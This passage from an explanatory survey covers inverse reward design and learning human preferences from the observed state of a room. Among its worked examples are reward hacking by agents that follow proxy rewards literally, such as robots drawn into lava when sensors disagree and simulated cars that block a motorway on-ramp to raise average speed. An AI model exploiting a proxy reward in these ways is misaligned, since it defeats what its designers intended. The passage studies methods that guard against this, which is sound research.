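which measures how much reward is available in the environment if $w_i$ is true. The robot then looks for a path that compares well with the alternatives under every sample. If the shortcut and the detour were the only paths, their worst scores would be −2.1 and −4.0, and the robot would drive into the lava. It has in effect compared the two possible mistakes: a needless detour wastes 4 units of reward, but crossing harmful lava loses only 2.

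Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the training features worked best in their trials. They thought this was because the training and test maps were similar, so the robot could usually find a path much like a familiar one. They expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

### Milder forms of caution

Worst-case planning ignores probabilities. A less cautious rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies Bayesian IRL to a version of the lava example. The learner is almost certain of the reward of every tile except one, for which its prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. After learning, a planner that uses the mean reward goes through the unknown tile, because that route has a value of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for going round. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the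 value of the route through the tile to 2.7, so the planner goes round.

Another rule replaces a path's uncertain reward with

$$-\frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \mathbb{E}_w\big[\exp(-\lambda\, w \cdot f(\tau))\big].$$

This is close to the mean when $\lambda$ is near zero and approaches the worst case as $\lambda$ grows. The next table gives the shortcut's score under each rule. The detour always scores −6, so the robot crosses the lava whenever the shortcut scores higher.

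| Rule | Lava harmful with probability 50% | Lava harmful with probability 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −5.0 | −2.6 |
| Exponential rule, $\lambda = 1$ | −7.3 | −5.7 |
| Mean minus two standard deviations | −11.0 | −6.2 |
| Worst case | −8.0 | −8.0 |

Only the exponential rule with $\lambda = 1$ both avoids the lava at even odds and accepts a 10% risk. Subtracting two standard deviations gives a score of −11, which is lower than any reward the path could have. All these rules except the mean still need a reference point.

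*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) makes a similar connection for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models with a reward model fitted to people's comparisons. It derives the mean, the worst case and penalties for uncertainty from one pessimistic formula. It also shows that a natural-looking Bayesian derivation favors uncertain answers instead of penalizing them, so being Bayesian about the reward does not by itself make an agent careful. If the probability that an answer is good rises exponentially with its reward, averaging over the uncertainty scores uncertain answers above their mean reward. On the lava map, such a rule could score the shortcut at −2.7.

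### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD with worst-case planning in Lavaland, a set of grid worlds based on Alice's story. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The four conditions differed in what the robot could sense.

| Condition | What the robot senses | How a literal robot goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
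| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | Training never tests the weight on lava |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors, each with indicators for grass, dirt and target | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers for each cell, with no indicator for lava | A reward fitted to the familiar terrains gives lava an arbitrary value |
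| Classifier features | The output of a classifier that knows only grass, dirt and target | The classifier labels some lava as target |

In the side-effect and hacking conditions, the researchers picked the proxy at random. In the other two conditions, they used the weights for target, dirt and grass given earlier. For the raw observations, they sampled 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains and fitted a linear reward to them.

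In the reward-hacking condition, the two sensors always agree during training. A proxy that relies on either sensor therefore produces the same behaviour, so IRD treats the two proxies as equally likely. On the test map, the sensors disagree about lava, and a cautious robot heads for a cell that both identify as the target.

The experiments measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava on the test map. Robots that combined IRD with worst-case planning touched lava less often than robots that followed the proxy literally, in both the side-effect and the hacking conditions. The results were similar when the robot used raw observations and had no feature for lava. Rewards that implicitly penalised the unfamiliar readings were as likely as the one Alice had written, and the cautious planner took them into account.

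Every method did much worse with classifier features. The classifier puts each lava cell into one of its three categories, so it has a good chance of labelling at least one as the target, and a single mistake is enough to attract a robot that takes the reward literally. IRD also does worse because the robot plans on the classified map, and classification is not a linear function of the raw observations. The inference therefore has to find a linear reward that reproduces this behaviour before it can work out where that reward is uncertain. This is worrying in practice because a designer is quite likely to write a reward on top of a classifier.

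The experiment supports a fairly narrow claim, because everything unfamiliar in Lavaland is bad and the measure counts only contact with lava. A robot that never left its starting cell would have had a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose their planner after comparing its settings in the side-effect and hacking conditions, so the planner was tuned to the problems it was tested on there.

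### The cost of caution

Outside Lavaland, some unfamiliar things are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Suppose the unknown cell on the shortcut has a weight of −6 or +20, and the robot is 99% sure that it is +20. The expected reward is 17.7 for the shortcut and −6 for the detour, but a worst-case planner still takes the detour. The milder rules lose less reward through this kind of caution, but they still lose some, and the losses become more frequent as the robot meets more new things.

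*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an alternative to pessimism. Its method has an agent vary its behaviour to suit each plausible reward in proportion to that reward's probability. In a test on mathematics problems, the researchers trained the language model Gemma 2B with an ensemble of noisy judges supplying the reward. The method was more robust than both standard training and pessimistic versions that used the lowest judge's score or subtracted the standard deviation. Varying behaviour this way suits a model that can try many answers, but Alice's robot would drive into lava half the time if it gave even odds to a reward that favours doing so.

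Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. Answering a question takes Alice some time, but her answer can remove uncertainty that the robot would otherwise have to work around.

### Asking the designer to compare rewards

In ordinary IRD, Alice chooses once from all the proxies she could write. In active inverse reward design, which Mindermann and colleagues proposed, the robot offers her a small set of proxies and asks which is best, then repeats with a different set. After each answer, the robot applies the IRD update with the offered proxies as the only alternatives, so the normalising constant becomes a short sum.

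When the robot asks about pairs, Alice also has to compare rewards that are not her favourite. A perfectly reliable designer who chooses the best of ten proxies has ten possible answers. If the robot instead asks about pairs until it knows her whole ranking, there are $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ possible results, so it can learn more.

To choose a question, the robot computes its expected information gain,

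$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big],$$

where the entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable something is. A question has a high value of $H(\text{answer})$ if the robot can't tell what Alice will say. Subtracting the other term rules out questions that are unpredictable only because Alice herself would be guessing. The robot builds up its set of proxies one at a time, adding whichever increases the gain most. It can also ask a feature query, in which it fixes most of the weights and Alice sets one or a few herself.

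Mindermann and colleagues tried this with 20 questions in two settings. In the flight-shopping task, the robot chose among 100 flights with 20 features each. In Chilly World, a 10 × 10 grid with walls and 20 hot or cold objects, the robot was supposed to approach the hot objects and avoid the cold ones. The researchers measured regret, the true reward that the robot loses by not behaving optimally, in 100 new environments.

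After about five answers, small questions worked better than ordinary IRD, even when the robot picked them at random. Large questions did better at the start because the answers quickly show what is best in the training environment, but after that the robot learned more from comparisons between inferior options. Choosing the questions actively improved the results further, and the one-at-a-time search did as well as a search over 10,000 random questions. The robot planned with the posterior mean throughout, so it seems that a robot can do well without a cautious planner when the answers it gets are good enough.

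But the answers came from a simulated designer that followed the IRD observation model, and the robot assumed the correct value of $\beta$. Real people might find it hard to compare two rewards that both lead to poor behaviour. Mindermann and colleagues also concede that active IRD can't find the weight of a feature that is absent from its single training environment. Lava is absent, so the robot couldn't learn its weight even if Alice answered all 20 questions.

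### Designing for one environment at a time

To learn about lava, the robot needs evidence from an environment that contains some. Designers normally adjust one reward until it works in every environment, but fixing it for one often breaks it for another. Ratner and colleagues make it easier to cover many environments by letting designers write a separate proxy for each. The robot then combines the proxies as described earlier.

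Ratner and colleagues recruited 30 people to set reward weights for grid worlds and 60 to set them for a seven-jointed robot arm. The arm had to move around a table, a vase and a person, and participants weighted its distance from each object and from the person's head and torso. Averaged over the two studies, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time than writing one for all of them, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. In the grid worlds, participants rated the separate process 5.49 for ease of use and the joint one 2.35.

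In that comparison, the robot literally followed the joint reward that participants wrote. Separate rewards still did better when the robot instead treated the joint reward as evidence, as in IRD, so the benefit came from dividing up the task as well as from the inference.

Further studies, with 80 participants each, varied the environments. The advantage of separate design shrank to an average of 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. It was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. With all five present, designers had to weigh every terrain at once even when they designed separately, and with only two, both methods were easy. Separate design saved a significant amount of time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

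These studies also found a tradeoff between how easy a reward is to write and how informative it is. In some environments, many different rewards produce the desired path. Participants finished those faster, but a robot that learned from them had higher regret on new maps, because many wrong rewards were still consistent with what it had seen. Harder environments may therefore be a better use of a designer's time.

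### Letting the robot choose the environment

A designer still has to think of putting lava in a training environment. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot helps find such environments. After the designer writes each proxy reward, the robot searches a large collection of possible environments for the one where her next proxy would be most informative. The designer then writes a reward for that environment alone or revises her existing reward to cover it too.

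The information-gain formula shows why this could help with lava. On a map with no lava, both hypotheses about the lava weight predict the same proxies, so the robot expects to gain no information. On the earlier map, with one cell of lava on one route and four cells of dirt on the other, it expects to gain 0.66 bits of the one bit needed to go from even odds to certainty.

He and Dragan used a simplified driving task in which a car has to merge into the leftmost of three lanes among two other cars and two traffic cones. The robot considered 64 of about 274,000 development environments in each round and took about four minutes to compute a proposal. With simulated designers, this method reached lower regret than picking environments at random or picking the most crowded ones, even though the robot assumed that the designers were at least ten times as reliable, in terms of $\beta$, as they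 were.

He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own university to design rewards over four rounds with each method. There was no known true reward to compare with, so they counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding, leaving the road or driving too fast. The robot's proposals led to the fewest violations on average. In some of the most useful proposals, the car broke none of these rules, though in several it narrowly missed another vehicle. An engineer who searched only for collisions would not have found these. Others looked easy, such as a nearly empty road on which the current reward still made the car crash.

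This is fairly good evidence that a robot can find gaps in a reward before its designer does, though the experts were few and local, and the roads were simple. He and Dragan warn that the method works best when the collection of environments includes everything the robot will meet later, and that the robot may otherwise fail in unanticipated ways. For example, the robot can't propose a map with lava on it if nobody has put lava into the simulator.

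When the designer keeps revising one reward, the update treats each revision as new evidence about all the environments so far, so it counts her decisions about the early ones repeatedly. This is the copying problem described earlier, and it could make the robot overconfident.

A robot can ask for demonstrations instead of rewards. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. She always keeps the cup upright, but passes the laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been busy with the cup. The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells her that it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks her to show it again with that in mind. In simulation and with a real robot arm, asking such questions recovered the reward better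 than asking random ones. However, this signal could not reveal lava either, because a feature that never appears does not vary.

### Learned reward models and rewards written by language models

As of late 2026, no published work seems to apply the IRD posterior itself to a learned reward model or to a reward written by a language model. For learned reward models, a plausible reason is that IRD assumes someone chose the reward's weights for the behaviour they would produce, whereas a learned model's weights come from fitting people's comparisons. A system can estimate its uncertainty directly from those comparisons, for instance by training several models and checking where their predictions differ.

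Later work has kept the cautious planning. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) deals with a system that generates several answers and returns the one its reward model scores highest. Generating more answers makes it more likely that one will get a high score by mistake, so the method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each score. In the paper's theoretical model, the true reward depends only on features that the training data covers, and the reward model's errors involve only the other features. Under these assumptions, caution doesn't reduce the true reward, because unfamiliar features never make an answer better. This doesn't hold for Alice's robot, because something unfamiliar can be valuable, as in the pot of gold example.

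Rewards written by language models seem to suit IRD better, particularly when the model tests a reward and revises it based on the resulting behaviour. But IRD would still have to assume that the final reward produces good behaviour in the environment where the model tested it.

The recent method closest to IRD does not make that assumption. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from a written proxy and learn a correction to add to it. They train an agent on the current reward, then ask a person whether its behaviour is better than that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. The correction stays close to zero where the proxy already agrees with the person's choice. Where it disagrees, the method favours lowering the reward of the behaviour she rejected over raising the reward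 of the one she chose.

IRD assumes that a proxy reward works well in the environment for which the designer wrote it, and one test shows how this assumption can fail. A proxy for traffic flow rewards the average speed of the cars on a motorway, and the trained cars learn to block the on-ramp so that nobody else can join. IRD would treat this as roughly what the designer wanted. A few comparisons by a person can correct the mistake, but the person has to see the bad behaviour first, whereas IRD is meant for environments that nobody has looked at yet.

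Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their method on traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and a small gardening game, using simulated preferences. Given the same number of comparisons, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. The method produces a single repaired reward rather than a posterior, so the agent has no estimate of where that reward might still be wrong. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

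## When an unlikely or unstable state is evidence of a preference

Writing rewards, answering questions and giving demonstrations all take up a person's time, but learning from the state of her room takes up none, because she has already arranged it for her own purposes. Shah and colleagues' method relies on the fact that much of the order around people would not exist if nobody had wanted it.

*Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) gives the example of an elaborate house of cards. People who walk into a room and see one start to move more carefully, even if they have never been in this situation before. Evolution can't have prepared them for it, but they know that a house of cards does not build itself. Somebody must have put a lot of effort into it, and almost certainly cared about the result. Even visitors who would enjoy knocking it down know that they would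 be destroying something.

### Why improbability is not enough

Every order of a shuffled deck of 52 cards has a probability of 1/52!, or about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷. Whichever order turns up was extremely improbable, yet it is no sign that anybody wanted it. What counts is how much more probable a state $s$ is if somebody wanted it than if nobody did. This is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by it:

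$$\frac{P(\text{wanted} \mid s)}{P(\text{not wanted} \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{wanted})}{P(s \mid \text{not wanted})} \times \frac{P(\text{wanted})}{P(\text{not wanted})}.$$

For a jumbled deck, the ratio is about 1 at most. Someone arranging the cards on purpose could have wanted any order, so this particular jumble is hardly more likely if someone arranged the deck than if nobody did. For a deck sorted by suit and rank, the ratio is about 8 × 10⁶⁵ if one in a hundred people who arrange a deck choose exactly that order. A robot that initially put the chance that someone had arranged the deck at one in a billion would be practically certain of it after seeing the sorted cards.

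The same calculation works for things that last. Suppose a fragile object stands in a room that people use. It survives each day with probability 0.90 if they are indifferent to it and 0.99 if they care. If the days are independent, the likelihood ratio after $n$ intact days is $(0.99/0.90)^n = 1.1^n$.

| Intact days | Probability if people are indifferent | Probability if they care | Likelihood ratio | Belief that they care, from even odds |
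|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 6.7 | 87% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.61 | 117 | 99% |

By contrast, a boulder's survival is almost no evidence that people want it there, even if they adore it, because it would almost certainly have survived anyway. The ratio can never exceed $1/P(s \mid \text{not wanted})$, since no probability is greater than 1. If the boulder survives each day with a probability of 0.99999 when nobody cares about it, the ratio after 50 days can't be more than 1.0005. Lindner and Shah make the same point about the carpet in Alice's room, which would look the same whatever she thought of it.

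A day counts only if people use the room that day. If the house had stood empty for those 50 days, the object would have survived either way and the ratio would be 1.

The robot also has to be sure that the object was in danger. Suppose there is an even chance that the object is out of reach, where it survives each day with probability 0.999 whether or not anyone cares about it. The ratio after 50 days then drops from 117 to 1.6, because a safe position explains the long survival about as well as careful people do.

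A broken object is evidence of indifference, but the evidence weakens with time. If the robot finds the object broken after 20 days, its belief that people care falls from 50% to 17%. If it instead finds the object broken after 50 days, its belief falls from 50% to only 28%, because even careful people would quite often have had an accident by then.

### Improbable states and unstable states

A house of cards is both improbable, because cards do not stack themselves, and unstable, because a draught can bring it down. A state can have one of these properties without the other, and the two support different conclusions.

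A neat circle of stones on a moor is unlikely to form by chance, but it is stable. Whoever laid the stones must have wanted a circle there. The stones will stay in place for centuries without upkeep, so the circle's survival, however long, is not evidence that anyone still wants it.

A room at 20°C on a 0°C day is in an unstable state. Suppose that without heating, the difference between indoors and outdoors halves every six hours. The room would be at 10°C after six hours and close to 1°C after a day, so something must have heated it recently. The faster a state decays, the more recent its upkeep must have been. But recent upkeep doesn't always reflect a current preference, since a thermostat can keep an abandoned house warm until the fuel runs out.

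Alice's vase fits neither description. It would stand for centuries if left alone, but people walking around would eventually knock it over if they took no care. Its survival is evidence that they have avoided hitting it, not that they have maintained it.

Some states look unlikely but arise naturally, so they are not evidence of a preference. Matter scattered at random would almost never form a sphere, but gravity pulls any sufficiently large body into one, so a round planet is about as likely without anyone's preference as with it. The same goes for the six-fold symmetry of a snowflake, which comes from the way ice crystals grow. Both should be compared with what physics produces, not with a random arrangement. But a snowflake is also unstable, so finding one intact in a warm building in July is strong evidence that someone is keeping it cold.

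An anthill is improbable and unstable, since soil does not pile itself up and rain wears the pile down. A tidy anthill is evidence that ants maintain it. A robot can learn about Alice's preferences from it only if she could easily have destroyed it, for instance if it stands in the middle of a lawn that she mows every week.

A cluttered desk can mislead a robot in the opposite direction. Its owner may seem not to care how it is arranged, but she may know where everything is, and a robot that tidied it would destroy an order she relies on. Suppose eight things lie on the desk in order of how often she uses them, with the most useful nearest. Chance would produce that order once in 40,320 times. A robot could notice this if it knew her habits, but not if neatness were its only feature.

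### What happens by default

To compute the denominator of the likelihood ratio, a robot needs a model of the default dynamics, meaning how the world changes when nobody cares about the thing in question. A mistake in this model can reverse the robot's conclusion.

Suppose a robot can tell a dusty vase from a clean one, and at first considers it equally likely that Alice wants the vase clean, does not mind, or wants it dusty. Dust settles on a vase unless somebody wipes it off. A robot that knows this might give a dusty vase a probability of 0.10 if she wants it clean, 0.95 if she does not mind and 0.99 if she wants it dusty. A robot that wrongly thinks vases stay clean until somebody dirties them might use 0.01, 0.05 and 0.90 instead.

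| The robot's model of dust | What it finds | Alice wants the vase clean | She does not mind | She wants it dusty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust settles by itself | Clean vase | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Dust settles by itself | Dusty vase | 5% | 47% | 49% |
| Only people make vases dusty | Clean vase | 49% | 47% | 5% |
| Only people make vases dusty | Dusty vase | 1% | 5% | 94% |

With the right model, a clean vase is strong evidence that Alice wants it clean, while a dusty one doesn't show whether she likes dust or just ignores it. With the wrong model, a dusty vase makes the robot almost certain that she likes dust, and it might leave the vase dirty or even undo her cleaning. A sensible prior reduces this error but doesn't remove it. If the robot had started with a 2% belief that she wants dust and split the rest equally, the wrong model would still have raised that belief to 38%, compared with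 4% under the right model.

A robot with no model of the default dynamics could try to preserve whatever is common. If it saw many intact vases and few broken ones, it would protect vases. But it might also stop people from putting up warning signs near cliffs, because most cliffs have none.

A robot could learn how dust behaves by watching an empty room, without knowing anything about anyone's values. Learning how people treat things they don't care about is harder, because the robot would have to watch people who are indifferent to something and already know that they are indifferent.

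### Measuring optimisation

Several researchers have tried to define in general terms when a state, or a system's behaviour, results from pursuing a goal. Most of their definitions compare what happened with a baseline, and differ mainly in the baseline used.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from an agent's preference ordering and asks how improbable it is that an outcome at least this good would have come about without any optimisation. With $u$ for the agent's preferences and $P_0$ for the probabilities without optimisation, the power in bits is

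$$-\log_2 P_0\big(u(s') \ge u(s)\big),$$

where $s$ is the actual outcome and $s'$ a random one. An outcome that only one in a million random outcomes would match has about 20 bits.

If the only preference concerns whether the fragile object is intact, its survival scores 3.0 bits on Yudkowsky's measure after 20 days and 7.6 after 50. The corresponding log likelihood ratios are 2.8 and 6.9 bits. The numbers are close because Yudkowsky's measure here equals the upper limit on the log likelihood ratio, and careful people come near that limit. In other cases the two can differ widely. A commenter on the post compared the measure to a p-value, because it includes better outcomes that did not occur and leaves out how an optimiser would behave. If every possible optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do as well only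 once in 1,024 times.

In response to the problem of the shuffled deck, Yudkowsky also argues that attributing a goal is worthwhile only if it shortens the total description of what happens. If 30 coin flips give a random-looking string, some mind might have wanted exactly that string, but describing it as a goal takes as many bits as describing it as a result, so the goal saves nothing. Similarly, if a coin always lands heads, there is no need to add that it wants to land that way.

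The right baseline $P_0$ depends on the case. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* allows it to be what happens if the agent does not act or if she takes some default action. Not acting works well as the baseline for a heated room. It fails for the vase, because the vase would have survived if Alice had never entered the room, so its survival would not be evidence that she wanted it intact. The baseline there has to be what happens if Alice walks around without caring about the vase. Treating every arrangement of matter as equally likely is even worse, because a round planet would then have an enormous number of bits for anyone who likes spheres.

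In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint focuses on robustness rather than improbability. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even after being disturbed. His example is a team building a house inside a sealed chamber with food, power and materials. If someone removes a few walls overnight, the builders put them back. A satellite is not an optimising system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. Nor is a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle, because a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return.

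Flint compares the target with the basin, so he needs no probabilities for a world without optimisation. His definition identifies states that are maintained, whereas Yudkowsky's identifies improbable ones. A heated room with a thermostat warms up again after someone opens a window for a while. A stone circle does not repair itself when somebody kicks a stone away, though it may have many bits of optimisation in Yudkowsky's sense.

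Flint's definition also covers a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley, and presumably a planet that gravity keeps round. *Defining optimization* accepts such cases but treats agents as more interesting. So even a strong tendency to return to some state isn't necessarily evidence that anybody wants it. The range of disturbances that a system can overcome helps to show whether a preference is involved. In Flint's example, a barrier stops a rolling ball, but a robot that wants the ball at the bottom can lift it over. A robot that sees only one state can't test disturbances, though it can sometimes work out which ones the state has already survived.

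### Attributing goals to behaviour

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, come closest to the likelihood-ratio argument. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Their baseline is a device, which they describe directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs. They describe an agent by the function it optimises. If devices and agents are equally likely beforehand, then for a path $\tau$

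$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{M_g(\tau)}{M_d(\tau) + M_g(\tau)}.$$

$M_g(\tau)$ is the probability of the path averaged over many possible goals, and $M_d(\tau)$ is its probability averaged over many possible devices. A falling stone counts as a device, because wanting to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, because the rule "start heating when it is cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

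Orseau and colleagues tested the formula by moving a triangle along different paths in a grid world with four coloured balloons. The possible agents each wanted to reach one of the balloons, while the possible devices reacted only to their last move and the cell in front of them.

| Path of the triangle | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
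| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Makes 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

An inefficient path is stronger evidence of a goal than a direct one. If a balloon is hard to reach, a device would be very unlikely to get there by chance.

The results depend on which goals the formula includes. When the triangle turned at each wall, the formula rated it as more likely to be a device than an agent. Orseau and colleagues comment that the simple rule removes the impression that the triangle wants to avoid walls. But avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so the formula could not have identified it as the triangle's goal. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It was classified as a device until they allowed agents to change goals, and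 then as an agent.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses random behaviour as the baseline. It fits the Boltzmann policy for a given goal to a system's behaviour by choosing the best value of $\beta$, then measures how much better that policy predicts the behaviour than uniformly random choices would. A mouse that can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69. These scores are natural logarithms of a likelihood ratio, so each step by the second mouse doubles the odds that it is pursuing the cheese rather than moving at random. A system that can't affect the outcome always scores zero, as the boulder example would suggest. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure does not distinguish seeking something from avoiding it.

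In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) count an attribution of beliefs and a goal as permissible if the system's behaviour would be optimal given those beliefs and that goal. They show that, without a baseline, every system has at least one permissible attribution. Any deterministic system also has one under which its actual behaviour is the only optimal behaviour. This attribution includes the belief that any departure from that behaviour would permanently end the system's chances of reaching its goal. A falling stone could therefore count as an agent that believes it must fall exactly as it does to reach its goal.

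McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge to attempts to detect agents from their behaviour, such as that of Orseau and colleagues. It defeats any test based only on whether some goal fits the behaviour. It is less of a problem for a Bayesian, who can give a very low prior to a goal tailored to one behaviour, just as Yudkowsky's rule about short descriptions rules out the random-looking string. But the conclusion then depends heavily on the prior, and McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework does not identify which attributions are more natural or useful.

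Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no measure of this kind can be objective. One of their examples replaces the mouse with a stone. The stone can't move, so its behaviour would be the same whether it acted randomly or pursued cheese as well as possible. They acknowledge that the rule about systems without influence may handle this case. Their stronger objection concerns how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Likewise, Alice may want this vase whole, or only want no broken glass on the floor. A likelihood ratio can compare such descriptions only after somebody has listed them and worked out where their predictions differ. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still treats a mathematical definition of goals and beliefs as unfinished work.

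### How people infer an agent from order

People make these inferences from infancy. In a 2010 study by Newman and colleagues, which Lopez-Brau (2023) describes in *The Social Representation of the Physical World*, 12-month-olds watched a ball turn a messy pile of blocks into neat columns. Infants look longer at unexpected events, and these infants looked longer when the ball had no eyes or other animal features. When it had such features, the tidying did not seem to surprise them. Ma and Xu (2013) found that 9-month-olds associated a regular sequence of colours with a human hand rather than a mechanical one.

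Adults also consider natural causes. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) reports that people stop inferring an agent from order when a natural force such as gravity could have produced it, and sometimes even take the order as a sign that no agent was involved. This is the right response to round planets and snowflakes, which natural forces produce.

Lopez-Brau and colleagues measured this kind of judgement in 160 adults. Each participant saw 34 pictures of one to three blocks in a box with a hole in the top, and judged how likely it was that a person had moved some of them after they fell in. A stack far from the hole, for instance, made people suspect that somebody had intervened. People's judgements had a correlation of 0.86 with the predictions of a model that dropped the blocks 10,000 times in a physics simulator and checked how closely the results matched each picture.

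The model includes only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the probability of the scene if nobody touched the blocks. That may be enough here because the participants had no reason to expect a person to make one arrangement rather than another. The experiment therefore does not settle whether people also consider what somebody would have wanted. The researchers also told different groups that the blocks were light or heavy and the box short or tall, which changed the answers slightly, in sensible directions.

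Too much order can suggest a machine instead of a person, because people make small mistakes. Lopez-Brau tested whether human-looking errors attract attention in two experiments with 200 adults each. In each experiment, half the participants looked for a slightly crooked tower of blocks among perfectly straight ones, or the reverse, in pictures shown for three quarters of a second. In the first experiment, they found crooked towers more accurately than straight ones (a sensitivity score of 2.94 against 2.29) and faster (0.83 seconds against 0.90). The other half saw towers whose blocks had been pulled apart, and their advantage in accuracy was only 0.27, compared with 0.65 for the intact towers. The second experiment gave similar results. Since some advantage remained when the blocks were apart, part of the effect may just be that an irregular thing stands out among regular ones.

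Missing traces can be evidence too. Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021), in *What happened here?*, found that children can work out what somebody did from the traces she left, and that they consider how hard a trace would have been to hide when they interpret its absence. This matters because it changes the likelihood ratio. If crossing a muddy yard leaves footprints 95% of the time, finding none lowers the probability that somebody crossed it from 50% to about 5%. If the yard is paved and crossing it leaves prints only 5% of the time, finding none lowers the probability only to about 49%.

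People also make the same mistake as the robot with the dusty vase. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner note that people tend to see agents even where they have no clear explanation of what happened. They connect this tendency with the argument that order in nature must have a designer. Someone who does not know how ice crystals grow will greatly underestimate how likely a snowflake is to form without a designer.

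## Inferring a reward from one observed state

The likelihood ratio for a single vase is easy to work out, but a room contains many things that Alice might care about, and her actions could have led to its present state in many ways. Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), accounts for all of these things and possible histories together. The robot arrives at time 0 and observes the state $s_0$. It assumes that Alice has been acting in the room for the previous $T$ steps, starting from some state $s_{-T}$, and that she is Boltzmann-rational with unknown reward weights $w$. It then searches for the weights that would make her most likely to have left the room in state $s_0$.

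### The probability of a state

If the robot had watched Alice, it could use the probability of her path, as maximum causal entropy IRL does. It has seen only the end of the path, so it adds up the probabilities of every path that ends there:

$$p(s_0 \mid w) = \sum_{s_{-T},\, a_{-T},\, \dots,\, s_{-1},\, a_{-1}} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, w)\; \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

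With a single choice, the sum has only one term. Suppose that going round the vase costs Alice 1 and breaking it costs her $v$. Then

$$P(\text{intact} \mid v) = \frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1} + e^{-v}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1-v}}.$$

This gives the same likelihoods as before, 0.27 for $v = 0$ and 0.95 for $v = 4$, a ratio of about 3.5 to 1 in favour of care. If the vase was never near her route, the ratio is 1.

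Suppose the robot doesn't know where Alice started. The vase was in her way if she started on one side of the room, but not if she started on the other. If she was equally likely to start on either side, the probability of an intact vase is the average of 1 and the formula above, which gives 0.63 for $v = 0$ and 0.98 for $v = 4$. The ratio falls to about 1.5 to 1, just as it fell for the fragile object that might have been out of reach.

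### An average over possible pasts

RLSP finds the weights by gradient ascent. It starts with a guess, works out which small change to the weights would raise $\ln p(s_0 \mid w)$ fastest, makes that change and repeats. The gradient is

$$\nabla_w \ln p(s_0 \mid w) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid s_0, w)\; \nabla_w \ln p(\tau \mid w).$$

The last factor is the gradient that IRL would use if the robot had seen Alice follow path $\tau$. In a world without randomness, this gradient equals the features of that path minus the features that the current weights predict. The factor before it is the probability that Alice followed $\tau$, given the observed state and the current weights. RLSP therefore averages the IRL gradient over every possible past path, weighting each path by its probability.

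In the example with two starting points, suppose the robot starts with $v = 0$. If the vase was in Alice's way, the robot expects her to have broken it with probability 0.73, so finding it intact gives a gradient of 0.73. If the vase was not in her way, the robot expects it to be intact, so the gradient is 0. Given $v = 0$ and an intact vase, the probability that it was in her way is 21%. The overall gradient is $0.21 \times 0.73 + 0.79 \times 0 \approx 0.15$, so the robot raises its estimate of $v$, but more slowly than if it knew the vase had been in her way.

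### Computing the gradient

Even in a small room, there are too many possible pasts to list one by one. With five actions and 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion action sequences. Shah and colleagues instead use dynamic programming, which works through the time steps in order and keeps only running totals for each state.

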